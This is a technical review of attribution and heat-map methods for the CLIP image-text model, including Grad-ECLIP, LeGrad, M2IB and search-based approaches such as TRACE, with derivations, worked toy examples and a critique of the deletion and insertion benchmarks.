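According to Zhao and colleagues, softmax attention in CLIP is extremely sparse, with a few patches getting nearly all the weight. The softmax exponentiates the similarities between queries and keys, so a patch whose similarity is 5 lower than another's gets about 1/150 as much attention. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) also found that raw attention maps highlight a few pixels very strongly, often in the background.

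Any map that multiplies by attention inherits these spots. Zhao and colleagues attribute the confusing maps they got from raw attention, rollout and Chefer propagation to these spots. GradCAM on patch tokens doesn't multiply by attention directly, but it highlighted unrelated points, as an earlier section described.

A sparse map can still be correct. If the class token gets 90 percent of its new content from five patches in the last layer, a correct map of that layer has five bright patches, even if none of them is on the dog.

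### From the score to a value for each patch

Grad-ECLIP starts from the running sum in the class token. If we leave out the feed-forward blocks and treat the final projection $P$ as linear, the image embedding is a sum with one term per attention layer, plus a term for the token's initial vector:

$$F_I\approx P\big(x_{\text{cls}}^{\text{start}}\big)+\sum_{l}P\big(o_{\text{cls}}^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $o_{\text{cls}}^{(l)}$ is what attention layer $l$ adds to the class token. The similarity score is the dot product of the normalised image and text embeddings, so it splits the same way, into one share per layer. For images, Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer's share.

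They then approximate the score as a linear function of that layer's output, with one weight for each channel $c$ (each entry of the vector):

$$s\approx\sum_c w_c\,o_{\text{cls},c},\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial s}{\partial o_{\text{cls},c}}$$

These weights give the approximation the same gradient as the real score but not necessarily the same value, so the contributions may not add up to the score.

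The layer's output is itself a weighted sum of value vectors, $o_{\text{cls}}=\sum_i a_i v_i$. Substituting this gives one term for each patch:

$$s\approx\sum_i a_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}$$

By the identity that Cui and Fan derived for Chefer propagation, the term for patch $i$ equals its attention weight times that weight's gradient. So for a single head, the derivation has arrived at the one-layer version of Chefer propagation, a method that Zhao and colleagues wanted to improve on. Grad-ECLIP becomes a different method only when they replace the attention weight $a_i$ with a looser one, $\lambda_i$:

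$$H_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big),\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_i-\min_j q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_j}{\max_j q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_j-\min_j q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_j}$$

$H_i$ is the map's value for patch $i$. The value entries $v_{ic}$ describe what the attention layer can pass from that patch to the class token. The channel weight $w_c$ is the gradient of the score with respect to entry $c$ of the layer's output. GradCAM averages its gradients over all the patches, but Grad-ECLIP doesn't need to because it takes the gradient at a single vector. $\lambda_i$ is the query–key similarity, rescaled so that the lowest patch gets 0 and the highest gets 1. It can reduce a patch's contribution but can't change its sign.

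For words, the method uses the end token instead of the class token. On a ResNet version of CLIP, it uses the attention pooling layer. Computing a map takes about 0.017 seconds, slightly less than with Chefer propagation. The method assumes a roughly linear path from the attention output to the embedding, so it doesn't directly suit models that mix image and text in further attention layers.

### Softmax and rescaled weights on three patches

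The table shows a made-up example with a single head. The similarities are already divided by $\sqrt C$, and "Gradient" is the dot product of the patch's value vector with the channel weights.

| Patch | Query–key similarity | Softmax weight | Rescaled weight | Gradient | Map with softmax weights | Map with rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 8 | 0.981 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.10 |
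| Dog's body | 4 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Lawn | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0 |

With softmax weights, the body is about 18 times darker than the head. Rescaling the weights makes the body brighter than the head, so the map covers the whole dog. But the formula doesn't depend on the second patch being part of the dog. If the patch showed a tree, the tree would be the brightest part of the map, even though less than 2 percent of the class token's new content came from that patch.

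Rescaling doesn't always loosen the weights, either. If the three similarities were 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, the softmax would give the patches nearly equal weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, but rescaling would give them 1, 0.5 and 0. The map would then omit the third patch, even though that patch supplied almost a third of the content.

### What the replacement does to faithfulness

The original formula estimated each patch's contribution to the score. The modified version keeps the gradients and value vectors from that estimate but uses rescaled weights that CLIP never computes, so the sum over patches no longer approximates anything in CLIP.

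Zhao and colleagues argue that the softmax is "not appropriate as a spatial weight" because it picks out only the largest activation, while important information may sit in several places. They also show that with softmax weights, the map looks much like raw attention. If so, the weights in the last layer are so uneven that they largely determine which patches contribute, and the text makes little visible difference. Such a map is disappointing, but it could still be accurate, since CLIP itself uses the softmax.

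A better argument for looser weights comes from removing patches. In the example, the softmax contributions add up to 0.104. Removing the body from the attention step lowers this approximated score only to 0.100. Removing the head, which contributed most, raises it to 0.295, because the softmax shifts nearly all of the head's weight to the body, which has a larger gradient. A map with looser weights gives some credit to patches that CLIP would use if others were missing. This may partly explain why Grad-ECLIP does well in deletion and insertion tests, which the next section covers.

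The ablation only partly tests whether the looser weights improve faithfulness. Zhao and colleagues compared the rescaled weights with softmax weights only in pictures, but they measured the effect of removing the spatial weights by setting every $\lambda_i$ to 1. Their measure is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. On ImageNet classification, with the correct class as the text, removing the weights lowered it from 0.137 to 0.118. When the task was to find the right COCO image for a caption, it fell from 0.033 to 0.001. The query–key similarities are clearly useful, but showing that rescaling them works better than putting them through the softmax would require the same tests on the softmax version.

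### One head instead of twelve

Zhao and colleagues also ran the attention layer with a single head to produce the maps, although the ViT-B/16 model they used has 12. This changes the forward pass, including the class token's output, so the map explains a slightly different network.

For example, suppose head 1 has similarities of 4 for a dog patch and 0 for a lawn patch, while head 2 has the reverse. Each head gives 98 percent of its attention to the patch with the higher similarity. If the score depends only on head 1's channels, almost all the content that affects it comes from the dog patch. Merging the heads adds the two dot products together, so the patches tie and get half the attention each. The lawn patch then appears to supply half the content in head 1's channels, although head 1 gave it only 2 percent of its attention.

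In the example pictures, the single-head version concentrated on the named object, while the version with several heads also highlighted some of the surroundings. Maps from individual heads marked different regions, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the heads preserve different information and help the model encode context. But if CLIP's real heads use the context, a map that leaves it out is less faithful, even if it looks neater. Zhao and colleagues present no deletion or insertion results for this choice alongside the pictures.

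### How many layers to include

The derivation gives every layer a share of the score, so Grad-ECLIP can also add up maps from several layers. Zhao and colleagues tested this on COCO, using CLIP to retrieve either the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image. They again scored the maps by insertion area minus deletion area.

| Layers used, counting back from the last | Image map: finding the image | Image map: finding the caption | Word weights: finding the image | Word weights: finding the caption |
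|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.051 | −0.006 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| 4 | −0.044 | −0.065 | 0.025 | 0.064 |
| 8 | −0.183 | −0.244 | 0.030 | 0.077 |
| 12 | −0.147 | −0.187 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

They therefore use one layer for images and eight for text. (The image test stops at half the pixels, so even a random order would probably give a negative value.)

A map of the last four layers did much worse on images than a map of one layer, which is odd because Gandelsman and colleagues' replacement tests imply it should be more complete. Zhao and colleagues suggest that lower layers hold less semantic information and add noise. The rescaling could also be responsible. Softmax weights add up to one in every layer, but rescaled weights can add up to almost any number, so a layer that contributed little to the score can still dominate the combined map.

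### LeGrad: the gradient without the attention

LeGrad removes the attention weight altogether and uses only its gradient. It works through the layers one at a time:

1. Average the layer's output tokens, including the class token, and take the dot product with the text embedding. This gives a separate score $s^l$ for layer $l$.
2. Compute the gradient of $s^l$ with respect to every attention weight in the layer.
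3. Set negative gradients to zero.
4. Average over the heads and over all the tokens that do the attending. This leaves one number for each token that receives attention.
5. Drop the class token's number, average the maps of all the layers, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

For a layer with $h$ heads and $n$ patches, the value for patch $j$ before the last step is

$$E^l_j=\frac{1}{h(n+1)}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{ij}}\right)^{+}$$

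where $A^l_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to patch $j$.

This gradient doesn't depend directly on how much attention a patch received, so LeGrad measures where extra attention *would* raise the score. In the three-patch example, the "Gradient" column shows the map this rule gives for the class token alone. The lawn receives 0.1 percent of the attention and the dog's head receives 98 percent, yet the lawn comes out twice as bright. LeGrad is therefore best read literally as a measure of sensitivity, which is what Bousselham and colleagues call it.

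Unlike Chefer propagation, LeGrad can highlight a patch that received no attention. It also adds the layers' maps instead of multiplying matrices, which avoids the double counting described earlier. It processes 96 images per second, compared with 21 for Chefer propagation. But it shares the flaw of discarding negative values inside each head.

Chefer propagation also differentiates CLIP's real output for every layer, while LeGrad differentiates a new score for each layer, the similarity between that layer's average token and the text. CLIP never compares the average token of layer 6 with a text, for example, and its training gives no reason for the two to match. Even in the last layer, the average includes the final patch tokens, which have no effect on CLIP's similarity score. For a 12-layer model, LeGrad therefore averages maps from 12 scores that the model doesn't use.

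### LeGrad's results on CLIP-type models

Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad mainly on OpenCLIP. One test used 36,702 validation images from OpenImagesV7, covering 5,827 labels, in which people had marked individual points as on or off an object. A point counted as highlighted if the map's value there was above 0.5 after rescaling. The other test was Chefer and colleagues' pixel-removal test on ImageNet. Here, each LeGrad map explains the score for the correct class. The table shows the results for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

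| Method | OpenImagesV7 overlap | Least relevant pixels removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 48.38 | 52.27 | 13.97 |
| Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition | 9.44 | 52.81 | 14.26 |
| Chefer propagation | 5.87 | 49.28 | 17.70 |
| GradCAM on patch tokens | 8.72 | 45.26 | 22.86 |
| GradCAM on attention heads | 5.87 | 39.68 | 34.12 |
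| Raw attention | 0.94 | 46.97 | 20.23 |

LeGrad's overlap on OpenImagesV7 is five times that of the next best method, but in pixel-removal tests it beats Chefer propagation by only three or four points and roughly ties with the decomposition. Most of its lead in localisation probably comes from the threshold. A sparse map has a few values near 1 and almost everything else near 0, so very few points pass the threshold. The removal tests use only the order of the pixels, and on them raw attention beats both versions of GradCAM, despite its overlap of only 0.94.

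On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images with outlined objects, LeGrad reached an overlap of 58.66 percent, compared with 47.47 percent for Chefer propagation. The score for Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition needs checking, because Bousselham and colleagues list it as 40.26 percent, while Gandelsman and colleagues reported 54.50 percent. The two papers' scores for raw attention, GradCAM and Chefer propagation agree to two decimal places. If the higher number is the right comparison, LeGrad's lead over the decomposition shrinks from about 18 points to about 4.

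In the layer ablation, maps that used fewer layers did better on the removal test of faithfulness for ViT-B/16, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding for images. But localisation, measured by overlap on OpenImagesV7, improved with more layers. Choosing the number of layers by overlap would therefore have given a map that did worse on the removal test.

For the larger models, using features from more layers improved results in both tests until the gains levelled off. On ViT-L/14, the area under the accuracy curve when the least relevant pixels were removed first was 49.32 with only the last layer's features and 54.48 with features from all layers. Discarding negative gradients also helped, since the all-layer version scored 52.01 without that step. The most influential layer, according to LeGrad's own gradients, was the last one in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but the penultimate one in MetaCLIP's,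 which has the same architecture. That is a reasonable argument against relying on a single fixed layer, as the Chefer demos do by default.

LeGrad also works on SigLIP, a dual encoder similar to CLIP that ends in attention pooling, by differentiating the pooling layer's attention weights. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, LeGrad scored 17.55 and Chefer propagation scored 21.15 (lower is better). On OpenImagesV7, LeGrad's overlap was 25.40, compared with 1.94 for Chefer propagation.

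With SigLIP, every method highlighted the same background regions whatever the text was, the same problem that Li and colleagues found in CLIP with empty captions. Bousselham and colleagues made a map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and set the explanation to zero wherever that map exceeded 0.8. This removes the background regions, but they may well raise the score for every text, in which case a map of the raw score should keep them.

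### Adding noise instead of taking gradients

M2IB (multi-modal information bottleneck) finds important features by masking the rest with noise. In Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, each feature $f_i$ in a chosen layer becomes $m_i f_i+\sigma(1-m_i)\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The feature is unchanged when $m_i=1$ and replaced by noise when $m_i=0$. For each image–text pair, a short optimisation adjusts the $m_i$ to keep the cosine with the other embedding high while letting through as little information as possible. The features whose $m_i$ stays high form the map. The same procedure on the text encoder gives word weights. The optimisation uses gradients, but the map isn't made of them. The map depends heavily on the layer, the noise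 strength $\sigma$ and the penalty $\beta$ on information. Wang and colleagues tried 27 combinations of these settings and scored each by fine-tuning CLIP on images without the marked regions and measuring how much worse it became. For ordinary web images, the scores ranged from 5.63 to 12.72 percent, with both extremes in the same layer. They then used this kind of score to compare M2IB with other methods, which probably gave it an advantage even though the test images were different. They acknowledge the sensitivity to settings and advise caution. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) proposes a version meant to remove both the randomness and the dependence on these settings.

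## What happens to the score when the marked pixels are removed

Most claims that one CLIP map is more faithful than another rest on deletion and insertion tests. Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on eight methods with the same CLIP model, and their own method, Grad-ECLIP, came first. On photographs with class names, Chefer propagation ranked in the middle and GradCAM near the bottom. How well these rankings reflect faithfulness depends on the details of the test, some of which change the results a lot.

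### Accuracy on 50,000 photographs

Zhao and colleagues test CLIP's ViT-B/16 model on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. In the main version of the test, the maps explain the score for the correct class name. The deletion test removes 0.5 percent of the pixels at a time, about the area of one patch token. After every step, CLIP compares the damaged photograph with all 1,000 class names, and the researchers record how often the correct name scores highest. They stop after 100 steps, when half the pixels are gone. The insertion test also stops at the halfway point, when half the pixels have been added.

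The area under each curve is simply the average accuracy over the 100 steps.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 |
| GradCAM on patch tokens | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 |
| Chefer propagation | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 |
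| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |

GradCAM's −0.074 means that CLIP's accuracy averaged 34.2 percent as the pixels GradCAM ranked highest were removed from the image, but only 26.8 percent as the same pixels were added to a blank image. CLIP was more accurate without the marked pixels than with only those pixels.

The comparison is uneven because the deletion image has more visible pixels than the insertion image until the last step, when they have the same number. At step 10, for example, the deletion image still has 95 percent of its pixels and the insertion image has only 5 percent. Suppose accuracy rose in a straight line from 0 with no pixels visible to 0.70 with all of them visible, regardless of their order. Deletion would then average 0.525 and insertion 0.175, so a map with no information would score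 −0.35. Real curves aren't straight, and the comparison includes no random order, so we don't know what a random map would score, though it is probably below zero. A negative value therefore doesn't show that a map is worse than random, and a positive value is harder to reach than it looks.

The methods also rank differently on insertion and deletion. CLIP Surgery ties with Grad-ECLIP on insertion but does much worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletion steps don't remove the pixels that matter most. Chefer propagation leads GradCAM by 0.099 overall, but 0.093 of that comes from insertion, so the two are almost level on deletion.

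MaskCLIP ranks third, which is a little surprising because it uses neither gradients nor attention weights. It passes the value vectors of the last attention layer through the linear layers that follow, then computes the cosine similarity between each result and the text embedding. It may rank this high because those value vectors, unlike the final patch tokens, feed into CLIP's similarity score.

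Chefer propagation's value is positive in only one of the four versions of the test. It is 0.025 when the maps explain the correct class and −0.007 when they explain the class that CLIP predicted. If an answer counts as correct whenever the right class is among the top five, the value is −0.010 with the correct class and −0.055 with the predicted one. Grad-ECLIP stays between 0.113 and 0.172 in all four versions.

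Maps of the correct class do better because they can turn CLIP's wrong answers into right ones. If CLIP mistakes a fox for a dog, using a map for "fox" may add the fox-like parts first and correct the answer. This improves the map's test result, although the map doesn't explain why CLIP chose "dog".

### Captions instead of class names

Zhao and colleagues repeated the image test on COCO, using full captions as the text. CLIP had to find the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image, as they removed or added pixels in the image.

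When the task was to find the image and only the first result counted, GradCAM came last of the eight methods at −0.069. Raw attention scored −0.046, Chefer propagation −0.017 and Grad-ECLIP, again first, 0.033. When the task was to find the caption, GradCAM scored −0.101, raw attention −0.038, Chefer propagation 0.012 and Grad-ECLIP 0.051. This version of GradCAM uses the caption, but on both tasks it did worse than raw attention, which produces the same map for every caption.

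CLIP Surgery ranked second on ImageNet but fifth on image retrieval, behind Chefer propagation. One possible reason is that its subtraction step works best with a list of competing class names, which a single caption doesn't provide.

The test on words removes or adds one word of the caption at a time, for five steps.

| Method | Finding the image | Finding the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.278 | −0.459 |
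| M2IB | −0.233 | −0.419 |
| Rollout | −0.017 | −0.032 |
| Chefer propagation | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.030 | 0.077 |

(The published table prints Grad-ECLIP's two values the other way round, but its own insertion and deletion scores give the order shown here.)

Chefer propagation beats rollout in both tasks, as expected, since rollout's word weights ignore the image. Raw attention does very poorly on words. As its top-ranked words were added back to an empty caption, CLIP found the right image only 0.7 percent of the time on average. The same method was mediocre but usable on images, so a result for one of CLIP's encoders is weak evidence about the other.

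### The same maps compared with object outlines

The localisation test uses 12,419 outlined photographs from ImageNet-S. The table shows three measures from this test next to the removal results. "Share inside" is the proportion of the map's total value that falls within the outline.

| Method | Removal, ImageNet | Removal, COCO images | Pointing game | Share inside | Mask overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
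| Raw attention | −0.134 | −0.046 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Rollout | −0.128 | −0.065 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| GradCAM | −0.074 | −0.069 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| M2IB | −0.028 | −0.033 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Chefer propagation | 0.025 | −0.017 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.070 | −0.037 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

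In the pointing game, the brightest spot lands on the object far more often with Chefer propagation than with GradCAM, but GradCAM's maps overlap the object masks better. Chefer maps have a few bright patches and little else, which is enough to do well in the pointing game but covers only a small part of the object.

CLIP Surgery has the highest mask overlap because it gives high values to almost the entire object, which Zhao and colleagues also blame for its poor deletion score. Grad-ECLIP shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Setting all its spatial weights to 1 worsens the removal result (see the previous section) but raises the overlap from 0.29 to 0.33.

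MaskCLIP has the oddest results. It ranks third on mask overlap, yet only 14 percent of its map's total value lies inside the outline, about the same as for raw attention. Low values spread over a large background can add up to much of the total, but they disappear once a threshold turns the map into a mask.

Zhao and colleagues say that localisation doesn't necessarily indicate faithfulness. The distinction is easy to miss in their results because Grad-ECLIP leads on most measures of both.

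### Problems with the test

Heavily masked photographs are unlike CLIP's training images, and this probably affects some maps more than others. A map with one smooth blob reveals a recognisable piece of the photograph, while a scattered map reveals specks. The blob will therefore tend to score better on insertion, even if CLIP used scattered evidence. Deletion has a different problem, because cutting a banana out exactly along its edges leaves a banana-shaped hole, which CLIP may recognise.

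The fill colour can also change the result. Suppose the map correctly marks a black cat, and the test replaces deleted pixels with black. The first few steps hardly change the picture, so accuracy stays high and the map looks unfaithful. With a white or grey fill, the same map would do much better.

The score a map explains can also differ from the output the test tracks, as the toy photograph in the first section illustrated. Zhao and colleagues track the similarity score for an individual example, but the benchmark uses accuracy. This mismatch puts any map of the raw cosine at a disadvantage, including those from GradCAM, Chefer propagation and Grad-ECLIP. CLIP Surgery may have an advantage on ImageNet because it subtracts what the class names have in common.

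Stopping at half the pixels sensibly keeps the most heavily damaged images out of the deletion test. But it also means the insertion test never restores more than half an image, so that test uses only the stranger pictures. The early steps of the deletion curve are probably the most trustworthy part of the benchmark, and Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy dropped fastest with Grad-ECLIP in those steps.

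The p-values in the paper are less informative than they look. Most of Grad-ECLIP's leads have p < 0.001, but the test pairs the steps of two curves rather than the images, and neighbouring steps are almost the same measurement. This hardly matters for the main result because the sample is so large. With 50,000 images, the sampling error of an accuracy is about 0.002, far smaller than the 0.067 gap between Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery.

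A more serious concern is that the benchmark comes from the paper that introduced Grad-ECLIP. The paper chose how many layers to use by running the removal test on the same COCO validation split that it then used for the comparison. Grad-ECLIP's lead on words doesn't depend on careful tuning, since it beats Chefer propagation at every setting tried from two layers to twelve and does worse only with one. Its lead on images depends on staying near the top of the network, as it is ahead with one or two layers and behind with four or more. Chefer propagation also depends on how many layers it includes, so a fairer comparison would tune that too.

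### Why use the test anyway

Deletion and insertion measure how CLIP responds to a change in the image, which a comparison with outlines doesn't do. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that testing faithfulness requires intervening on the image, and that a plausible heat map isn't enough.

The tests also damage the image in the same way for every method. A clear win on both tests is hard to attribute to one artefact, because deletion starts from a nearly intact photograph and insertion from an empty one. The case for Grad-ECLIP over GradCAM is fairly strong because it wins clearly on both. The case for Chefer propagation is weaker, since nearly all of its difference from GradCAM on ImageNet comes from insertion.

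A test with people avoids damaged images. Zhao and colleagues showed 34 participants an image with two captions and asked which one CLIP would score higher. Participants were right 67.6 percent of the time without maps and 80.0 percent with Grad-ECLIP maps. Helping people predict CLIP's scores is closer to what most users want from an explanation, but the experiment was small, with five images per condition for each person. Everyone answered the questions without maps first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The reported p-value of 0.032 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.065. The experiment tested no other kind of map, so we can't tell whether GradCAM or Chefer propagation would have helped as much.

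### Who else has tested these methods

Part of the ranking also holds in Bousselham and colleagues' pixel-removal test on OpenCLIP, where Chefer propagation again beat GradCAM. Raw attention also beat GradCAM in that test, but GradCAM beat raw attention in Zhao and colleagues' ImageNet test. It is therefore unsettled whether GradCAM does better than a map that, like raw attention, ignores the text.

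In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Grad-ECLIP on a larger model, CLIP ViT-L/14. They used 5,000 photographs that CLIP classified correctly and cut each into 50 regions of similar colour, called superpixels. Each method's map ranked the regions, and the test tracked the probability of the class as whole regions were added or removed in that order. Each run continued through the entire image, so a random order should score close to zero if both tests use the same fill.

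The table also includes μ-fidelity, a different measure of faithfulness. It is calculated by covering random groups of regions and correlating the drop in the output with the map's total value for each group.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | μ-fidelity | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | −0.038 | 0.188 | not reported |
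| Grad-ECLIP | 0.649 | 0.279 | 0.370 | 0.160 | not reported |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.320 | 0.151 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.262 | 0.414 | 0.160 | 1,536 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.637 | 0.172 | 872 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.685 | 0.174 | 1,736 |

RISE and HSIC estimate a region's importance by running the model on many random masks. Grad-ECLIP performs roughly as well as they do, although it needs only one forward pass and a short backward pass. The people who ran this comparison had no stake in Grad-ECLIP, so their results are decent independent support for it. They did have a stake in PhaseWin, though, and they didn't include GradCAM or Chefer propagation in the CLIP tests.

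All the μ-fidelity correlations are below 0.2, so none of the maps predicts much about how the score changes when a random group of regions is removed. Plain gradients have the highest μ-fidelity in the table, ahead of greedy search, even though they do no better than chance on insertion and deletion. A method can find an excellent order for revealing an image and still assign values that predict little about the score for any other combination of regions.

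### Searching for the best order directly

If a good explanation is an order of regions that makes the output rise quickly, one can search for that order directly, without a heat map. Greedy search tries every region, keeps the one that raises the output most, and then tries each remaining region in combination with it.

Here is an invented example with three regions and the probability of "dog" when only the listed regions are visible.

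| Visible regions | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Lawn | 0.30 |
| Front of the dog | 0.25 |
| Back of the dog | 0.25 |
| Lawn and front | 0.40 |
| Lawn and back | 0.40 |
| Front and back | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.85 |

If greedy search scores only the visible part, it starts with the lawn. The probabilities after each step are then 0.30, 0.40 and 0.85, which average 0.52. Starting with the dog instead gives 0.25, 0.80 and 0.85, which average 0.63. The best single region is a poor first choice here because the probability rises sharply only once both halves of the dog are visible.

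To reduce such mistakes, search methods usually add a second term for what is left after removing the chosen regions:

$$F(S)=f(S)+\big(1-f(U\setminus S)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $S$ is the set of chosen regions and $U$ is the whole image. The lawn now gets 0.30 + (1 − 0.80) = 0.50, because the dog alone still scores 0.80. The front of the dog gets 0.25 + (1 − 0.40) = 0.85, so the search starts there.

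*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIMA, a method based on this idea, and tests it on CLIP and several other models. LIMA mainly compares embeddings instead of class probabilities, so its objective is closer to the similarity score. In each round, it also puts the most helpful region at the front of the order and one of the eight least helpful at the back. With 49 regions, this cuts the number of model runs from 2,500 to at most 1,660.

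LIMA includes a term that favours confident predictions, which Chen and colleagues added to keep the search away from masked images unlike the training data. The term probably has little effect. It can contribute at most 0.05, its weight, while the main embedding comparison has a weight of 20, so a cosine difference of 0.0025 is enough to cancel it. Confidence is also a doubtful guide to whether an image resembles the training data, because a network can make confident predictions about very odd images.

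PhaseWin, the method in the table above, saves time by not retesting every region at every step. It scans all the regions once, then searches only among those that scored reasonably close to the best one. It leaves the rest for a later scan, apart from very weak ones, which it drops. This halves the computation of greedy search but lowers the insertion score by 0.025.

### How TRACE works, and what it costs

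Greedy search can still make a bad start, since it adds one region at a time. Gu, Wang and colleagues therefore look for a good group first. Their method, TRACE (Top-k Region Attribution via Cross-Entropy), cuts the image into 64 regions and searches for the best set of eight. There are about 4.4 billion such sets, so it samples:

1. Draw 32 random sets of eight regions.
2. Run the model on each masked image and keep the seven sets with the highest class probability.
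3. Make the regions that appear often in those seven sets more likely in the next draw.
4. Repeat for five rounds and return the best set found.

This takes at most 160 model runs. To get a full order, TRACE ranks the eight regions, keeps just enough to reach 80 percent of the group's score, and uses greedy search for the rest.

On correctly classified photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14, starting from TRACE's regions raised greedy search's insertion area from 0.843 to 0.868. When the maps explained CLIP's mistakes, with the wrong class as the target, it rose from 0.724 to 0.753. Greedy search also had fewer regions left to sort, which slightly reduced the total number of model runs. In a smaller test on 100 images, the average was 3,733 runs per image with TRACE and 4,112 without it. Starting from eight random regions also saved runs but lowered the insertion area, so the gain comes from the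 choice of regions.

However, deletion got worse in the same test of 100 images, with the deletion area rising from 0.108 to 0.120. On CLIP's ResNet-101 version, it rose from 0.046 to 0.072, while insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685. This makes sense because TRACE considers only how well the chosen regions score on their own, not how much the score drops when they are removed. There may be no single order that is best for both tests.

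### How far gradient maps fall short

In the PhaseWin experiment, which gives the most direct comparison, greedy search beats Grad-ECLIP by 0.175 on insertion and has half the deletion area. So even the best gradient map in these benchmarks leaves a lot of room for improvement on these measures. Zhao and colleagues left search and random-mask methods out of their numerical comparison because of the computation they require, so Grad-ECLIP's first place in their table doesn't mean it is close to the best achievable score.

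Some of the gap arises because greedy search chooses regions using the same measure as the benchmark, class probabilities on masked images. Grad-ECLIP doesn't use masked images to make its maps, and it explains the cosine similarity instead of the class probability. It is fairer to conclude that greedy search shows what is achievable in this test than that its maps are twice as faithful.

The search results also show that CLIP is more confident about some partly masked images than about the complete photographs. Along the greedy path, the highest probability of the class averages 0.971. For plain gradients this figure is 0.908, and since their path ends with the complete photograph, complete photographs can't average more than 0.908. Hiding a distracting background could legitimately raise the probability, but a search through thousands of masked images will also find any that trigger the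 right answer through an artefact, and the test can't separate the two cases.

The same doubt applies to the TRACE paper's most striking result. Showing two large image question-answering models only the regions TRACE selected corrected 94 and 96 percent of their wrong answers in a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture. Because TRACE picked those regions by searching for a high probability of the corrected answer, the result shows that they can change the answer, but not that the models normally rely on them.

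Two maps that mark mostly different places can pass the removal test equally well, which is troubling for anyone who wants to know which parts of an image mattered. Gu, Wang and colleagues ran TRACE on CLIP with sets of four and sets of eight regions. After greedy search completed the order, the insertion areas were almost identical, at 0.868 and 0.872, but the four top-ranked regions from the larger sets matched the smaller sets only 43 percent of the time. Some of this mismatch comes from random sampling, and some arises because many regions of a photograph can stand in for each other.

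These search papers also share authors, with Hua Zhang on all three and Zihan Gu as first author of both PhaseWin and TRACE. As with Grad-ECLIP, the teams reporting the best results also built the methods. An independent comparison of GradCAM, Chefer propagation, Grad-ECLIP and greedy search on one CLIP model would be more useful than another small gain in the insertion area.

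## Maps for random weights and for objects that are not there

Deletion and insertion tests change the image, but one can also test a map by keeping the image and changing the model or the text. If the map looks the same after CLIP's weights are replaced with random values, or when the text names an object that isn't in the image, it may have little to do with how CLIP matched the original image and text.

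### Randomising the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks for image classifiers. The weight check replaces the trained weights with random ones, step by step from the output back to the input, and compares the map with the original after each step. The label check trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the shuffled labels (the paper's got more than 95 percent of the training images right) but can only guess on new images. Both checks leave a network that can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains the network's output should change.

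The checks are meant to catch maps that work like an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Such a program can draw a convincing outline of a bird without using any model.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight check in 17 steps on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also used smaller networks for digits and clothing.

| Method | What happened to the map as the weights became random | Result |
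|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed substantially | Pass |
| GradCAM | Changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | Hardly changed | Fail |
| Gradient times input | Still showed the bird, but with scrambled signs | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Still showed the bird, but with scrambled signs | Mixed |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. For the two mixed methods, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when the comparison used absolute values. GradCAM and Chefer propagation discard negative values, so their maps have no signs to compare.

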